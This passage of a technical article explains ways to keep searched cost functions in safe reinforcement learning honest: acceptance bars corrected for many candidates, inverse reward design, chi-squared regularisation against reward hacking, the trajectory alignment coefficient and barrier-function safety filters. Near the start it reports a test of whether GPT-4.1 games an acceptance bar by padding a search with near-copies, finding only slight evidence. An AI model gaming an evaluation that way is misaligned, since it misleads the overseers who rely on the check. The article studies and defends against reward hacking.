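which is negative for any $N$ of 3 or more. Starting from 50 candidates, thirty more with average scores lower the bar by about a sixth. A search can thus make its best candidate easier to accept by adding mediocre ones.

Gençay measured the effect by inserting 30 near-average copies into each of 12 recorded runs, which lowered the bar by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for $V$, based on data from earlier searches, reduced the fall to 0.05, and allowing the bar only to rise prevented it. There is only slight evidence that a language model exploits the flaw unprompted. When GPT-4.1 could see the bar, 69% of its candidates were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not and 64% with a bar that could only rise. Each figure is the median of only three runs.

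Even a bar that can only rise mildly discourages exploration. An unusual candidate widens the spread and raises the bar permanently, so a search that already has a promising candidate is better off adding ordinary ones. Counting near-copies as less than one candidate each would make this problem worse. By one measure, 100 strategies amounted to only six to eight independent ones, but Gençay kept the full count because adding many copies would otherwise lower both factors of the bar.

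This bar does not carry over directly to a search for zero violations, because once most candidates have perfect records, the spread of their scores shrinks towards zero and so does the bar. The rule of three, with its numerator raised to cover all the candidates, suits that case better, because it has no spread term and duplicate candidates can only make it stricter. For AutoCost's 350 candidates the numerator is 8.9. Showing that the winner's violation rate is below 0.1% would take about 8,900 clean episodes per candidate, or 3.1 million in all. Retesting only the winner would take 3,000 new episodes, so it is much the better choice when a simulator can supply them. The correction is mainly useful when new data isn't available, as for a trader with only one price history. Neither method can detect a fault in the score itself.

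### Restricting what the search may change

A simple restriction is to keep the benchmark cost during training and add the searched cost to it. AutoCost did this, and some violations returned when He and colleagues removed the benchmark cost. As long as the searched cost is never negative, the designer's rule still applies when the searched cost happens to be low in a situation the search never produced, but this does not protect people who walk between the circles.

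A stricter option is to search only over potential-based terms, which shift every policy's expected cost by the same constant. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that such terms are guaranteed to preserve the ranking of behaviours only if all the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states. If two warehouses start their robots in different places, the shift will usually differ between them, so the corrected cost limit must differ too.

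Potential-based terms cannot produce the safety margin that seems to have made AutoCost work. Suppose one route passes 10 centimetres outside a circle and another passes a metre outside it. Neither enters the circle, so both have a benchmark cost of zero. With a potential term added, the expected cost of each route is

$$J_{c'}(\pi)=0-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

The two totals are the same. If $\Phi$ is high near the circle, the closer route incurs more cost on the way in, but the extra is subtracted on the way out. IC4SRL, the cost that AutoCost found, adds cost for every step near the circle and never subtracts it, so the closer route has a higher total. No choice of $\Phi$ can create that difference. An engineer who wants a margin therefore has to let the searched cost change the task, and then needs some way to check the change.

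### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Both restrictions assume that the benchmark cost captures what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) instead treats a designed reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the environment the designer had in mind.

They describe each run by a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of steps on each kind of floor, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights $w^*$. The designer writes down weights $\tilde w$, and is more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$:

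$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in that environment, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed competence. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. If two candidates for $w^*$ differ only in the weight of something the training environment did not contain, the designed reward gives no reason to prefer either.

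Suppose the warehouse designer's simulator has plain floor and circles. The reward is −1 per step, with a further −10 for each step in a circle. A new warehouse also has a forklift lane, where the reward is the same as on plain floor. The true extra penalty for a step in the lane might be 0, 2 or 5, and if these were equally likely before, they still are. The robot can take a 10-step route with two steps in the lane, or a 16-step route that avoids it.

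| How the robot plans | Lane penalty it uses | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reward literally | 0 | −10 | −16 | short |
| Averages over the possibilities | 2.33 | −14.7 | −16 | short |
| Assumes the worst | 5 | −20 | −16 | long |

Averaging accounts for the size of the possible penalties but ignores how uncertain they are, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case.

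"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in grid worlds where the reward's designer had not anticipated lava. The training maps had only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5% of each test map. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the lava was unlabelled and the robots had only 50 numerical readings for each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier that had never seen lava first sorted the squares into the familiar types, because it could mistake lava for the target.

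A robot that plans for the worst also avoids new things that are harmless or useful, so it takes the long route even if the forklift lane is out of use. The method also works only if the true reward is among the possibilities the robot considers. If no feature distinguishes a forklift lane from plain floor, no set of weights can penalise the lane.

The central assumption of inverse reward design fits a searched cost well, because a search selects costs for the behaviour they produce in the training environment. But the search scores that behaviour with the benchmark cost. If the simulator includes people in the aisles and the benchmark adds no cost for hitting them, the method will treat this as evidence that hitting them is acceptable. Inverse reward design can therefore catch misspecification involving something new, but not an omission that was already present during the search.

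### Staying close to a trusted policy

A proxy may also be reliable only for familiar behaviour. Average speed is a fair measure of traffic flow while cars drive as people usually do, but not when a car parks on the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* derives a guarantee for policies that stay close to a trusted one, such as a cautious controller that engineers have used for years.

Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the steps that the trusted policy $\pi_0$ takes. For a new policy $\pi$, let $a$ be its average gain per step over $\pi_0$ on the proxy and $b$ its gain on the true reward, each in standard deviations. If $\pi$ never does anything that $\pi_0$ never does, then

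$$b\ge\frac1r\Big(a-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a'}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a')^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a')}-1,$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a')$ is the share of steps on which $\pi$ takes action $a'$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far apart the two policies are, and it is large when the new policy spends much of its time where the trusted one rarely went. The training method, ORPO, maximises the proxy minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To estimate $\chi^2$, it trains a second network to tell the two policies' steps apart.

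In the earlier example, the benchmark misses the harm in the gap between two shelves. If a trusted robot spends one step in 1,000 there and an optimised robot spends three steps in ten, $\chi^2$ is about 89. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to improve by more than four standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true gain. The KL divergence, the usual penalty in training language models, is only about 1.5 for the same change, because it grows much more slowly when a policy moves into rare states.

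It also matters that ORPO compares the states the policies reach, not just the actions they choose in each state. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at every step, so that their actions look very similar, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table shows the true reward in three tasks with the kind of faulty proxy Pan and colleagues studied. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

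| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks and produced a better policy than the trusted one, though only slightly better in the epidemic task. These results are optimistic, however, because the researchers tried several penalty weights and reported the one with the best true reward, which an engineer who needed the method could not measure.

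Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out this problem. They also found that ORPO's policies still visited some states that the trusted policy never had, because the network that compares the policies received too little training. Their own method maximises the lowest true reward compatible with the correlation, which gives the bound

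$$b\ge r\,a-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

This bound is tighter, but both bounds are positive exactly when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by the worst-case reward instead of the true one, and their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's. An engineer could choose $r$ the same way, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

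When a search aims at zero violation, the guarantee gives no assurance of safety, because a trusted robot that never enters a circle has a benchmark cost of zero at every step, and a constant has no correlation with anything. An engineer could still penalise distance from the trusted policy, with a weight set by judgement. This may be worthwhile where the old controller has a good record with real people, but it prevents the robot from learning a better route through places the old controller avoided.

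### Asking people to rank runs

REvolve has people judge policies after training. The trajectory alignment coefficient uses human judgement before any training, which makes it cheap to apply to every candidate. A person ranks a set of recorded runs from best to worst, and the candidate reward ranks the same runs by their total reward. For a cost, the run with the lowest total ranks first. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that allows for ties:

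$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times out of ten and crashes once has an expected reward of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward and people's preferences agree on the other five of the six pairs, so $\sigma=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. This coefficient looks fairly high, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, because it gives every pair the same weight.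 An engineer should therefore look at which pairs disagree as well as at the coefficient.

It can also expose what a benchmark cost leaves out. Suppose a warehouse manager ranks five runs. One enters a circle, and the manager puts it last. The other four stay out of the circles, and the manager ranks them by how much room they leave for people in the aisles. The benchmark cost agrees on the four pairs that include the bad run and ties the other six, so

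$$\sigma=\frac{4-0}{\sqrt{(4+6)(4+0)}}\approx0.63.$$

A searched cost could break those ties in the manager's order, in the opposite order or at random. The coefficient would show which of these it does, without a training run. He et al. did not make this comparison for IC4SRL.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water world. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they rated the work as much less demanding when they had it. But the ranking of 12 runs they relied on came from the task's true score, not from a person. The study shows that an accurate ranking helps, but not how accurate people's rankings are.

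A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the preferences of a real person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. In it, 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the total rewards of the runs in each pair. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests in the first group and 20% in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The work was also still laborious, as participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

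To avoid this labour, Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training objective. With $y=1$ if the person prefers the first run and −1 if the second, and $G_1$ and $G_2$ as the runs' total rewards, a reward model maximises the average of

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big).$$

For large $\alpha$ this approaches the coefficient itself. On three simulated control tasks, the method worked at least as well as the standard way of fitting a reward to preferences. However, once a program has fitted a reward to a set of comparisons, agreement with those comparisons is no longer an independent check, so the engineer needs new comparisons to test the reward.

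The choice of runs matters at least as much as their number. In the small food-and-water world, 12 varied runs gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. In their racing game, however, Ma and colleagues needed about 100 comparisons before the coefficient predicted anything useful. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) evaluates learned rewards on 500 runs, all recorded while a policy trained on the true reward. Such runs may include none of the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage. A set used to check a searched cost should therefore include runs by agents trained under that cost, and people need to see enough of each run to notice the harm.

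### Filters that override the robot

A safety filter acts while the robot is running. It checks each action that the policy proposes, and if the action could lead to an unsafe state, it substitutes a safe one. Many filters use a barrier function $b(s)$, which is zero or positive in the states that the filter accepts and negative elsewhere. The filter allows an action only if the next state $s'$ satisfies

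$$b(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,b(s),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

If the robot starts with $b(s_0)\ge0$, then after $t$ steps

$$b(s_t)\ge(1-\alpha)^t\,b(s_0)\ge0,$$

so it never leaves the accepted states. This property is called forward invariance. It covers every step of every run, including those in training, which is much stronger than a limit on average cost.

The difficult part is to find a function for which an allowed action always exists. Distance to the nearest circle will not do, because a fast robot can be outside the circle and already unable to stop. If $x$ is the distance to the circle, $v$ the robot's speed towards it and $k$ its maximum braking rate, a better choice is

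$$b=x-\frac{v^2}{2k}.$$

At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 2 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. When it is 1.5 metres from the circle, $b$ is −0.5, so the filter should have slowed the robot earlier.

Suppose a heavy parcel reduces the braking rate to 0.8 but the filter isn't updated. The robot now needs 2.5 metres to stop. At a distance of 2.2 metres, the filter calculates $b=0.2$ and accepts the state, but the true value is −0.3 and the robot will enter the circle. Using a pessimistic braking rate in the filter would prevent this but make the robot slower. An error in the unsafe set is more serious. If somebody is standing between the circles, the filter can let the robot hit them even though every condition in the proof holds.

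*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) discusses barrier functions together with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which uses a model of the system to compute every state from which the system can still avoid the unsafe set. On a grid with 100 points per dimension, this calculation covers a million points for three state variables and a trillion for six, so the exact version is practical only for simple systems.

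*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a barrier function and selects safe actions by querying a simulator for the result of each action, so it needs no equations of motion. The paper proves that a safe action always exists under its assumptions. In Safety Gym, the method had no violations even during training and earned 95% (±9 points) of the reward of leading safe reinforcement learning methods. AutoCost, tested on the same benchmark, aimed for zero violations only after training. The construction covers only collision avoidance in two dimensions, and the paper leaves the effect of errors in a learned simulator to future work.

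He, Zhao and Liu proposed an earlier version of this algorithm in 2021, before they built AutoCost. They objected that the algorithm needs a perfect prediction of the next step, and that filters in general need a model or prior knowledge that engineers seldom have. They also noted that IC4SRL, when mapped around a hazard, resembles a barrier function learned by a neural network, though learning such a function requires someone to mark safe and unsafe regions first. IC4SRL lacks a barrier function's guarantee, because nothing in AutoCost tests whether the robot can always find a safe next action.

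An engineer can train a policy with a searched cost and then run it behind a filter, which would catch some of the rare violations that a finite test had missed. The filter's record would also help detect overfitting, since a policy's perfect score was probably overfitted if the policy needs frequent correction on a new floor.

The table shows which failure each remedy can detect. Some remedies can limit a failure without revealing it.

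| Remedy | Detects overfitting | Detects misspecification | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar that counts candidates | yes | no | a full count, and a bar that mediocre candidates cannot lower |
| Benchmark cost kept in force | no | no, but it stops the searched cost from overriding the benchmark | a searched cost that is never negative |
| Potential-based terms only | no | no, but they stop the searched cost from changing the task | a limit corrected for the starting state |
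| Inverse reward design | no | yes, for things absent from the training environment | a list of possible objectives that includes the true one |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | no | gives a warning when the policy moves into unfamiliar states | a good trusted policy and a known correlation |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | no | yes, if the ranked runs show the harm | varied runs and careful human judgement |
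| Safety filter | yes, through frequent corrections in new conditions | no | an accurate model and a correct unsafe set |
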